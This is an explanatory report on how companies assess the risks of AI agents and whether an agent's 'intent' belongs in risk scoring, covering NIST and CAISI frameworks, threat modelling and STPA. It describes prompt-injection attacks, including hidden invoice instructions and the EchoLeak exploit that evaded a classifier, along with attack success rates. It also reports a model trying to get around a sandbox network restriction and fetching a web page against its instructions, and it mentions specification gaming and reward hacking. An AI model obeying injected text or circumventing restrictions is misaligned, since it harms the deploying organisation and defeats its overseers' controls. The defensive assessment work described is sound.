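# Enterprise risk assessment for AI agents, and whether intent should be a risk dimension

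## AI agents, risk assessment and the several meanings of intent

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, reconcile accounts and search internal records, often without a person approving each step. Enterprise risk assessment for agents means judging what harm each one could do, how likely that harm is, and which safeguards would reduce the risk to a level the company accepts. The chief information officer (CIO) and the chief information security officer (CISO) usually do this work, and they already have methods for assessing software and people. Agents resemble both in some ways, and specialists disagree about how well the existing methods apply to them. Much of the disagreement is about whether an assessor should consider an agent's intent, meaning what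 it is trying to do, as well as what it is able to do.

### The parts of an agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance for federal agencies is also followed by many companies. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as having two basic parts: one or more generative AI models, and "scaffolding software" that gives a model tools and lets it choose among many possible actions. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. For a company, the list of parts also includes credentials, which are the accounts and access keys the tools use to get into the company's systems.

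In an agent that handles supplier invoices, for example, the software sends the model a block of text containing the company's standing instructions, the task, and a description of each tool (read the mailbox, look up a purchase order, enter a payment). The model returns text that names one tool and the values to pass to it. The software makes that call using the agent's credentials, adds the result to the block of text, and sends the longer text back to the model to get the next step. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost. Because the model only produces text, the agent can act on the company's data only through its tools and credentials, so two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks.

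Because of this loop, the company's instructions and the text of an outsider's invoice reach the model in the same stream, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a line of white text on a white invoice could get the agent to change the supplier's bank details.

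Conventional accounting software can also pay the wrong supplier, but it does so by following a rule that a programmer wrote. Someone can read that rule, test it, and expect the same result next week. An agent's behaviour depends on the model's learned parameters and the text it reads. It may carry out the same task differently on a second run, or because a supplier worded an email differently. Testing still helps, but it covers only a sample of what the agent might do.

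Employees are flexible in the same way, and companies routinely give them access to mailboxes and payment systems. Companies can do this because permissions aren't the only restraint. Employees also have contracts, colleagues who notice things, a fear of dismissal or prosecution, and some sense of what the firm would never want. Dismissal and prosecution don't deter an agent, and it knows what the firm wants only through its training and the text it has received. It can also work faster than a supervisor can read. If the company runs two hundred copies of an agent, they all have the same weakness.

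### Likelihood, impact and threat sources

The ordinary method of judging such things appears in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which security staff usually call SP 800-30. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, and private companies may use it as they like. Risk, on its definition, is a measure of how far a potential event threatens an entity, and typically a function of two quantities:

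$$\text{risk} = f(\text{likelihood of the event},\ \text{harm if it occurs})$$

NIST's model does not specify $f$, so each organisation chooses its own algorithm for combining the values. Assessors determine likelihood in three steps. They estimate how likely the event is to start within a stated period, such as the next year, then how likely it is to cause harm once it has started, and then they combine the two estimates. The result is a score based on evidence, experience and expert judgement, which NIST says is not a likelihood in the statistical sense.

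A threat source is the person or thing that sets off a harmful event. The guide's example is a provisioning server, a machine that sets up accounts and resources for other systems, going offline. The cause could be a denial-of-service attack (a flood of hostile traffic), a deliberate act by a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. The outage is the same for the people waiting on the server, but the assessor treats these as five separate events because each has its own likelihood and remedy. A spare power supply, for example, does not protect against a malicious administrator.

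NIST sorts threat sources into four types, and the type settles what assessors rate.

| Type of source | What it covers | What assessors rate | How they score the likelihood that the event begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on its systems | Capability, intent and targeting | How likely the adversary is to start the event, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain" |
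| Accidental | Mistakes that individuals make in their everyday work | Range of effects | How likely the event is, or how many times a year it occurs |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, through ageing, lack of resources or conditions outside the expected range | Range of effects | As for accidents |
| Environmental | Disasters, and failures of outside infrastructure such as power and telecommunications | Range of effects | As for accidents |

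Security risk assessment already includes intent, which it rates on a five-level scale. The lowest level describes an adversary who wants to disrupt or deface systems and does not care about detection. The highest describes one who seeks to undermine or destroy a core function of the organisation. The scale combines how much damage the adversary wants to do with how much trouble it takes to stay hidden. Capability covers the adversary's expertise and resources, and targeting covers how deliberately it has singled out the organisation.

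There is no intent column for the other three types. Assessors rate the range of effects, meaning the share of the organisation's systems that the error or failure would involve, from few if any to almost all. They rate likelihood from historical evidence and other data, using a scale with defined frequencies. "Very high" means more than 100 times a year, "moderate" means between one and ten times a year, and "low" means less than once a year but more than once in ten years.

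### Where an agent fits

An assessor who wants to enter an agent as a threat source must first choose its type, which determines the later questions, but no type fits well. NIST defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government that conducts harmful activities or intends to, and an agent is none of these. The guide treats accidents as errors made by individuals. Structural failures include software failures, but only those that occur when software ages, runs short of resources or leaves its expected operating conditions. An agent that pays an invoice twice because it concluded that the first payment had failed has made a bad decision while running as built, which is not one of these failures.

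Suppose the invoice agent sends the company's whole supplier list, bank details included, to an outside address. As with the server, several causes could lie behind the one event:

- An attacker planted the instruction in an invoice.
- An employee with a grudge asked for the list.
- An administrator set up the outgoing mail tool with the wrong recipient.
- The model confused two similar addresses.
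- The agent had the task of settling a supplier's query quickly, and sent the full list because that was the quickest complete answer.

The first four cases fit the existing types fairly easily. NIST's catalogue of hostile events even includes a precursor to prompt injection, in which an adversary uses social engineering to make authorised users inadvertently expose sensitive information. The last case is harder to classify because the agent selected the action as a means to its goal, which resembles the adversarial type, but nobody involved wished the company any harm, which resembles the accidental type.

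If the assessor puts the agent in the accidental row, the likelihood score needs a history of past events. A new agent has none, and a change of model makes an existing record a poorer guide. The accidental row also leaves out what NIST calls "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method. Disks and floods don't do this, but an agent does something similar, without hostility, when a command is refused and it looks for another way to finish its task.

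Classifying the agent as an adversary works no better. Every level of the intent scale describes someone who seeks to steal, disrupt or undermine. An agent clearing invoices seeks none of these, so it would score zero or go unscored. Assessors could add a row for agents, since NIST offers the taxonomy as a starting point for organisations to adapt, but they would still have to decide what to rate in that row.

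### How CAISI divides the risks

CAISI published its request in January 2026 to gather advice from developers, users of agents and security researchers. It set aside the risks that agents share with all software, such as flaws in login mechanisms, and divided the rest into three groups. The first is adversarial attacks, either during a model's training (data poisoning, where someone corrupts the material it learns from) or during its use (prompt injection). The second is models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has deliberately planted. The third is models that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. CAISI's two examples of this are "specification gaming", in which a model meets its objective as literally stated but defeats its purpose, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives, which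 conflict with what people wanted from the system.

That third group puts the awkward case on an official list, which the 2012 guide does not do. Its wording covers any harmful behaviour by an uncompromised model, so it includes both the confused address and the over-quick answer, although both of CAISI's examples concern objectives and neither is a plain mistake. CAISI does not call any of this the agent's intent. The division also does not cover every cause. It has no separate group for an administrator's error in setting permissions, and CAISI expressly left out the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

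*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring novel security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that fundamental cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BSA, a software trade association, named four threats unique to agents, including autonomous behaviour that results in real-world actions.

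The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that the most common position in the filings was that NIST should add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks. It attributes this view to Amazon and Microsoft, among others. This is some evidence of what large suppliers would find workable, but it doesn't settle whether the additions should include a rating for intent.

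### Whose intent

Part of the trouble is that a single incident can involve four intents, and people often say "intentional" without saying which they mean.

The attacker's intent is what a hostile person or group wants to achieve. It is the one that NIST's scale rates.

The user's intent is what the person who set the task wanted done. Most users are honest, but their instructions are vague. For example, "clear the backlog" doesn't specify whether deleting old invoices counts. NIST's taxonomy already treats hostile users as adversaries, listing insiders, trusted insiders and privileged insiders. Careless users are a source of accidents.

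The organisation's intent is the purpose for which it approved the agent and the limits it set. In the NIST process, this belongs to an earlier stage, risk framing, when leaders decide their priorities and how much risk they will tolerate. Intent is also the standard for judging whether an action is out of scope, meaning outside the task the organisation authorised, even if the agent's permissions allowed it.

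Of the several meanings of intent, the agent's own intent is the contested one. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, defines it as the relation between the objective an agent was given, its constraints and the actions it selects over time. This definition does not depend on whether the agent is conscious.

These intents can conflict. In a prompt injection, the attacker is hostile, the user is honest and the organisation wants its invoices paid, while the agent pursues an objective it took from the attacker's text. Calling the agent malicious would be inaccurate and would probably mislead investigators. The over-quick answer involves no attacker, and the user and the organisation meant well, so only the agent's choice of means is left to examine.

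*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at MIT, defines "intentional" in a way that can apply to both people and machines. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. The team gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classified them by which entity causes the risk, whether it does so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after the AI system goes into use. Of the 1,480 risks it could code this way, the team coded 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and 30% as "other" because the source was unclear about intent or allowed for both.

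The even split shows that people who write about AI risk give the two kinds about equal space. It doesn't measure how AI goes wrong, because the figures count categories in published frameworks and aren't weighted by frequency or severity. A single reviewer coded each risk based on its description in the original framework.

Slattery and colleagues also break risks down by the entity that causes them. Their figures for each stage add up to about 23% of all risks for intentional risks from humans, about 20% for unintentional risks from AI systems, and 8% to 10% for intentional risks from AI systems. The literature therefore mostly associates intent with people and accidents with machines, much as NIST does, but a noticeable minority of risks don't fit this pattern.

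The definition does not say who must expect the outcome, which matters for agents. In one of the project's own examples of an intentional risk, someone has programmed an AI system to deceive, so the expectation is plainly the programmer's. But no person expected the invoice agent to send out the whole supplier list. Whether the agent expected it depends on whether "expected" can describe a step that a model wrote into its plan, and on whether anyone kept the plan. An assessor could therefore classify the event as intentional or as an accident, depending on how they read the definition.

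### Four ways to assess an agent

There are four views on what to do about this. The first is that assessment should start from attackers, because hostile people will find and exploit whatever an agent can reach. The second is that most failures are accidents caused by errors, misunderstandings and bad configuration, so assessment should use the methods of safety engineering. The third is that assessors should focus first on possible damage, whatever its cause, and should measure and reduce the blast radius, which is the scope and severity of the harm that remains possible after controls are enforced. The fourth is that assessment should also include the agent's own intent as a separate dimension, because the other three approaches miss harmful actions an agent chooses in pursuit of a legitimate goal.

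These positions overlap considerably in practice, and an advocate of any of them would want the invoice agent to have fewer permissions. Their advocates disagree about what caused the recorded incidents and whether anyone can measure an agent's intent well enough to score it. They also disagree about how far permissions and approvals can limit damage that comes by a route nobody foresaw, and whether a judgement about intent should change how a company monitors an agent and responds to incidents. The most practical disagreement is whether an intent score would change the decision about a particular agent once the assessor knows what that agent can access.

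## The view that assessment should start from attackers

Threat modelling examines a system from the position of someone who wants to abuse it. The assessor works out what that person could reach, what they could do with it, and what would stop them. Many security specialists want this practice at the centre of agent assessment, mainly because ordinary mistakes happen more or less at random and most do little harm, while an attacker searches for the most harmful input and uses it repeatedly.

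Suppose the invoice agent handles 50,000 invoices in a year and gets ten wrong, none of them seriously. Its error rate of 0.02% is a fair estimate for the invoices that suppliers sent. But none of those invoices was written to deceive the agent, so the rate doesn't measure how it would handle one that was. An attacker needs to find only one deceptive invoice that works. The same invoice will then probably work on every copy of the agent, and perhaps at other companies that use the same model.

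A public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security firm, shows that a model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models across 41 scenarios, trying to plant instructions in material that the agents were reading. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded only 0.5% of the time, but contestants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Some attacks also worked widely; one template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

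### Tracing the paths

The method has four steps. First, the assessor lists everything the agent reads. Besides the documents a user provides, this usually includes search results, tool outputs, messages from other agents and notes the agent saved earlier.

The next step is to mark the text that an outsider could write. This is easy to get wrong because text stored inside the company can still come from outside it. A purchase order is an internal record, for example, but a clerk may have pasted a supplier's wording into its comment field. Dziemian and colleagues placed their test injections where outsiders could write, including code comments, customer reviews, message fields and advertisements on web pages.

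The assessor then traces each marked item to the consequential actions it could lead to, such as paying, sending, deleting or running code. Because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, it is safest to assume that any outside text can influence any later tool call. An agent with four sources that outsiders can write to and five consequential tools therefore has up to twenty paths, and removing one tool eliminates four of them.

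Finally, the assessor names the barrier on each path. For the invoice agent, part of the result might look like this:

| What the agent reads | Who could write it | Worst action it could lead to | Barrier on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails and invoices | Anyone who has the address | Changing a supplier's bank details | A clerk confirms the change by telephone |
| Comments on purchase orders | Staff, and suppliers whose text staff paste in | Paying for goods that never arrived | The accounting system checks for a delivery record |
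| The agent's notes on earlier invoices | The agent, and so indirectly any supplier | Emailing the supplier list to a stranger | An instruction telling the agent not to |

The last row is useful because it shows a path with no independent barrier. The instruction depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. The assessor should also list the agent's access keys, because a thief who holds them doesn't need to deceive the model, as happened in the 2025 thefts through Salesloft's Drift chat agent.

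### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

Two public catalogues help an assessor avoid missing a path. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose lists of common software flaws many companies use as checklists. In December 2025 it released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (OWASP, 2025), and four of the categories correspond closely to the steps above.

"Agent goal hijack" comes at the start of an attack path. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decisions. "Memory and context poisoning" is a slower route. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* explains that an adversary plants false knowledge that affects later sessions or other agents. An assessor who traces only one session at a time would miss it. The other two, "tool misuse and exploitation"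 and "identity and privilege abuse", come at the end of the path, where the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully or acts with access it should not have.

OWASP's general remedy is "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. In the invoice example, that might mean letting the agent draft a change of bank details but not enter it.

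MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS includes case studies and groups techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. This grouping helps an assessor put the attacker's moves in order and find several places to interrupt them. A company could stop a theft of its supplier list when the hostile invoice arrives, when the invoice's text enters the agent's notes, when the agent opens the list or when the email leaves. Neither catalogue gives the likelihood of an attack on a particular company's agent, which depends on the paths an attacker could take through that agent.

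### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and files and adding what it finds to its context, the text the model works from. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot send out some of that material without the employee clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak, exposed any data in Copilot's context.

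*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025) attributes the flaw to a combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out, which it calls the "lethal trifecta". Each is an ordinary feature of an office assistant. *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* (Windows Central) reports that the standard settings were enough to leave a customer exposed.

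Microsoft had put barriers on this path. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack evaded both a classifier built to detect injected instructions and a control that removed links. An assessor who had followed the four steps would have found the path and could have correctly written "classifier" in the last column, but that entry would have been of little use until someone had tested the classifier by attacking it.

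Microsoft finished its fix for EchoLeak in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not need to take any action. It also reports no evidence of malicious exploitation, and Microsoft stated that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data. EchoLeak therefore supports the claim that serious attack paths can exist in a widely used product with a clean record, but it does not show that criminals were using them.

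### How often attacks succeed

Tests of prompt injection help an assessor estimate how likely an attack is to cause harm once it has begun, but not how likely one is to begin. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often a set of strong attacks succeeded against a late-2025 model: 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because the attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Assessors therefore can't calculate the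 risk from a persistent attacker using the one-attempt rate, and need results from tests with repeated attempts.

Models got much better at resisting prompt injection in 2026. The Gray Swan competition became a recurring event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the related benchmark, in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

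An attacker with more attempts and better tools does much better than that. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used groups of AI agents at Google DeepMind to search for injections in 100 scenarios. They switched off the protective software around the Gemini models, so their figures measure the models' own resistance.

| Test | Model attacked | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
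|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 | 2.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Muse Spark | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| DeepMind agent search | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |
| DeepMind agent search | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 / 320 | 66% / 90% |
| DeepMind agent search | Kimi K3 | 150 / 320 | 95% / 99% |
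| DeepMind agent search | GLM-5.3 | 150 / 320 | 99% / 99% |

The two tests can't be used to rank Claude against Gemini, because their attackers, scenarios and definitions of success differ. In the DeepMind test, an attack succeeded if the model made a harmless but unrelated tool call, which a model might do more readily than something visibly dangerous. Results also depend on the strength of the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when older Gemini models ran the search, but only 87% when Argon itself ran it. A good score can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model appears, even if the defending model stays the same.

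Protective software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. In *Prompt injection defenses*, Anthropic reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with no added safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's report on its own tests of a model) gives a rate of 3.7% with extended thinking and no safeguards. Mythos 5 had a rate of 29.7% under the same conditions, although its score on the Gray Swan benchmark was close to that of Opus 5. A company choosing a model for browser work would have learned little from the benchmark alone.

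The attacker failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's safeguards were on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, it would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a smaller search against Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's outside defences on, and it succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

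Comparing suppliers is even harder. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of agent work and OpenAI for one in their spring 2026 documents, while Google published none for Gemini 3. A buyer can ask for the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the safeguards in place, and should give less weight to any percentage reported without them.

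All these rates come from tests that favoured the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues let contestants see the agent's conversation and know exactly which action to aim for, and they call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Real attackers usually know less, but they can rent the same model and practise on it, and an agent may read thousands of outside messages a day. It seems reasonable to treat the model's resistance as a barrier that sometimes fails, and to require another barrier on any path that leads to serious harm.

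### Planting attacks inside a research assistant

The rates above mostly describe models, but a company deploys a whole agent with its own search tools, prompts and stages. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test one. Researchers from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera examined an assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, revises the summary and produces a report.

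Testers would normally plant a hostile document and look for its effect in the final report. If they saw none, they wouldn't know whether the assistant had resisted the attack or its search had never found the document. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the assistant as a graph, with components as points and the text passing between them as lines. They used injection probes to insert attacks directly into the user's request or the search results, and evaluation probes to measure the effect at three later stages.

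For each scenario, the team wrote down the entry point, the attacker's objective, the places to observe and the measure of success. They chose objectives by considering the worst outcome the agent's abilities allowed. They ran 21 attacks on each of 22 scenarios and repeated each attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. Scores could range from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success).

Attacks hidden in search results weakened from an average score of 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, while attacks in the user's own request stayed about as strong, at 0.42 and 0.44. The repeated rewriting apparently removed some of the planted material but left a harmful request intact because the request was the assistant's task. A company could use such a result to decide where to add a check.

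Average scores again understated the worst case. Attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios. When the team told the assistant not to include unrelated links or text, the average score in the retested scenarios fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded fully in each scenario. In a separate trial on harmful user requests, combining prompt rules with a small model that screened text cut the success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%.

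The exact scores deserve some caution because an AI judge assigned many of them, and it matched human scores exactly in 76.8% of a sample of 99 outputs. The assistant also followed a fixed sequence and had no tools except read-only search, so the study could not show what an injected instruction would do to an agent that makes payments. The study's method would apply to such an agent more readily than its scores would.

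### Harm with no attacker

A threat model traces harm that starts with an attacker, but plenty of harm has other causes. When the invoice agent pays a bill twice by mistake, there is no hostile text to trace. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out accidental failures caused by ambiguous goals or unfamiliar conditions.

Supporters of the attacker-first view reply that barriers built against attackers also stop mistakes. OWASP's list offers some support for this. TechRepublic's summary of tool misuse includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges as well as poisoned inputs. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* counts EchoLeak among the incidents behind the list, along with a case in which an agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database without an outsider causing it.

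The reply holds when the barrier controls the action itself, whatever led to it. If the invoice agent could contact only approved outside addresses, it could not send the supplier list to any other address, whether an attacker asked for the list or the model confused two names. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that during internal use, an early version of the model tried to get around a network restriction to search the web from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, though nobody had attacked it. The request failed because the sandbox lacked the weakness that the model tried to use.

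In another case from the same card, a near-final version of the model used a command-line tool to fetch a web page although its instructions forbade this. The restriction was only text, and the model reasoned its way past it. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but these cases show why a barrier's position matters more than the threat its designer had in mind.

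The reply fails for barriers that look for signs of an attacker. A filter for injected instructions would not stop the duplicate payment, because every document the agent read was genuine. Telephone confirmation of new bank details would not help either, since the money goes to the right supplier at the right account. A check for duplicate invoices would catch it, but a designer thinking only about theft might not include one. The problem is greatest for an agent that reads nothing an outsider can write. Under a strict threat model, such an agent would have few attack paths and a low risk rating, even if it had permission to delete the company's financial records.

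## The view that most failures should be treated as accidents

Safety engineers would say that an agent can be high-risk even if no outsider can reach it. They work on aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals, where attackers are rare and many serious losses happen while people and equipment are doing roughly what their designers expected. Those who want to assess AI agents in the same way argue that most agent failures will also involve no malicious intent. They think assessors should study which actions would be unsafe and what could lead to them, because looking for malice will usually find nothing and delay the repair.

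NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example of harm without a broken part. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was that the jolt of the legs unfolding triggered the touchdown sensors, and the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Such sensors normally register a jolt, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signal, so testing each part separately would have found nothing wrong.

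Groups of agents can fail in a similar way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and all four searched for it for four days while people told them it didn't exist. Inventing the list was an ordinary model error, but the file system worked properly and the later agents reasoned sensibly from what they found.

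### Deliberate and inadvertent causes

Banks have long sorted their operating losses by cause, and security specialists borrowed the idea. *A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (Cebula and Young, 2010), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, uses four classes: actions of people, failures of systems and technology, failed internal processes, and external events. It divides people's actions into inadvertent acts, deliberate acts and failures to act.

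Inadvertent acts include mistakes (a slip by someone who knows the correct procedure), errors (a wrong action by someone who doesn't) and omissions (leaving out a known step, often in haste). Deliberate acts are fraud, sabotage, theft and vandalism, and the definition requires an intent to do harm. Neither category covers things people do on purpose without meaning harm, such as skipping a second signature to pay a supplier on time. The invoice agent that sent out the whole supplier list because that was the quickest answer also fits neither category.

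The class of failed processes is more helpful for agents and has no equivalent among NIST's four types of threat source. It includes unclear responsibilities, careless handovers and a failure to review routine information. If the invoice agent pays a bill twice, an assessor using this class might discover that nobody had decided which system holds the final record of payment. The company can fix that without learning anything about the model.

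Nine years later, a team from Microsoft and Harvard divided machine learning failures in a similar way. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The unintentional failures include reward hacking, where a system trained by trial and error exploits a mismatch between its stated reward and what its designers wanted, and side effects, where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal.

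"Intentional" in this scheme refers only to the attacker, so harm from a system that pursues its goal too literally counts as unintentional. The AI Risk Repository defines intent by whether the outcome was expected, and could classify the same event as intentional.

An early count seems to favour the accident view. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight of them, about 9%. In two of the eight, the AI itself could be seen as malicious; one was a video-game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower human players. The count is weak evidence about today's agents, which didn't exist then, and a public database misses attacks that victims never notice or report. The count also measures only how often each cause occurs, while the case for starting from attackers rests mainly on how much damage an attack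 can do.

### Microsoft's taxonomy for agents

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presented a list of failure modes for agents as a continuation of the 2019 work. According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own products to find weaknesses, used failure mode and effects analysis. In this older engineering method, a team lists the ways a system could fail and works out the consequences of each.

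The taxonomy separates security failures, which cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society, for example by giving some customers worse service without any instruction to do so. It also separates novel failures, which occur only in agent systems, from existing ones, which also affect other AI systems but matter more in agents. For example, an attacker who interferes with the flow of work between agents causes a novel security failure, while memory poisoning is an existing one.

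Microsoft distinguishes safety failures from security failures by the type of harm, not by whether the cause was an accident or an attack. An agent that deletes a company's files by mistake causes a security failure because it makes the files unavailable, even though nobody attacked anything. If a company assigned all its safety failures to one team and all its security failures to another, both teams would have accidents to handle.

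Microsoft (2026) released the latest version, 2.0, in June. It adds seven categories and draws on a year of red-team tests on deployed agents. Microsoft made the update partly because open-source agent software had spread quickly. One example, OpenClaw, appeared in January 2026 and received more than 336,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The additions show the limits of any such list. A company that approved an agent in May 2025 after checking it against version 1.0 would not have checked for those seven categories. Assessors can look for them now that they are listed, but no version covers a failure by a route that nobody has listed. Adding a row marked "other" doesn't help much, because an assessor can't estimate its likelihood or choose a safeguard for it.

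### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, depends less on knowing the causes in advance. The analyst begins with the losses the organisation cannot accept and works back to the commands that could bring them about. There are four steps:

1. Name the losses, and the hazards (dangerous states of the system) that could lead to them.
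2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what receives them, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how those circumstances could arise, and set constraints to prevent them.

Suppose a company has an agent that tidies up its cloud storage to save money. The agent can delete volumes, which are virtual disks. The main loss is permanent data loss, and the main hazard is that a volume disappears while someone still needs it and no good copy exists. An engineer gives the agent its task, the agent sends commands to the cloud service, and the service returns an inventory with the date each volume was last used. The agent also has what STPA calls a process model, its picture of the system's current state. For a language model, this is mostly the text in its context.

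A command can be unsafe in four ways: not giving it may cause a hazard; giving it may cause a hazard; it may come too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it may stop too soon or go on too long. A single deletion has no real duration, so for this agent the fourth applies to the whole clean-up job.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | How it could happen with every part working | Constraint |
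|---|---|---|---|
| Command not given | Expired customer records stay on a volume after the legal deadline for deletion | The volume has no expiry label, so the agent's search does not return it | The records system supplies the list of expired volumes |
| Command given when unsafe | The agent deletes a volume that a quarterly payroll job needs | The company's rule treats 60 days without use as abandonment | Deleted volumes stay recoverable for 120 days |
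| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes the original before its backup is complete | The backup service returns "accepted", and the agent takes this to mean "finished" | The cloud service refuses deletion until it has verified a backup |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The job goes on to delete volumes that nobody reviewed | The agent repeats its search, and new volumes now match | Approval covers a fixed list of volumes and then expires |

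In the payroll example, data is lost without an attacker or a malfunction. The inventory correctly shows that nobody has used the volume for 60 days, and the agent applies the rule correctly. The data is lost because the inventory records only past use and doesn't show that payroll will need the volume again. An assessor who asked only how the agent might malfunction could easily miss this risk.

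The constraint would also work if the cause were different. A 120-day recovery period protects the payroll data whether the agent confuses two volumes or an attacker plants an instruction to delete the data, as long as the agent cannot shorten the period or empty the recovery store. STPA can therefore cover some causes that nobody has foreseen, because the analyst only has to foresee the command and the loss.

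STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, though. A CISO who must rank fifty agents by risk still needs a way to score them, and operational-risk methods usually base their scores on records of past losses. A new agent has no such record, which is also a problem for NIST's accidental category.

### Behaviour that assessors cannot characterise

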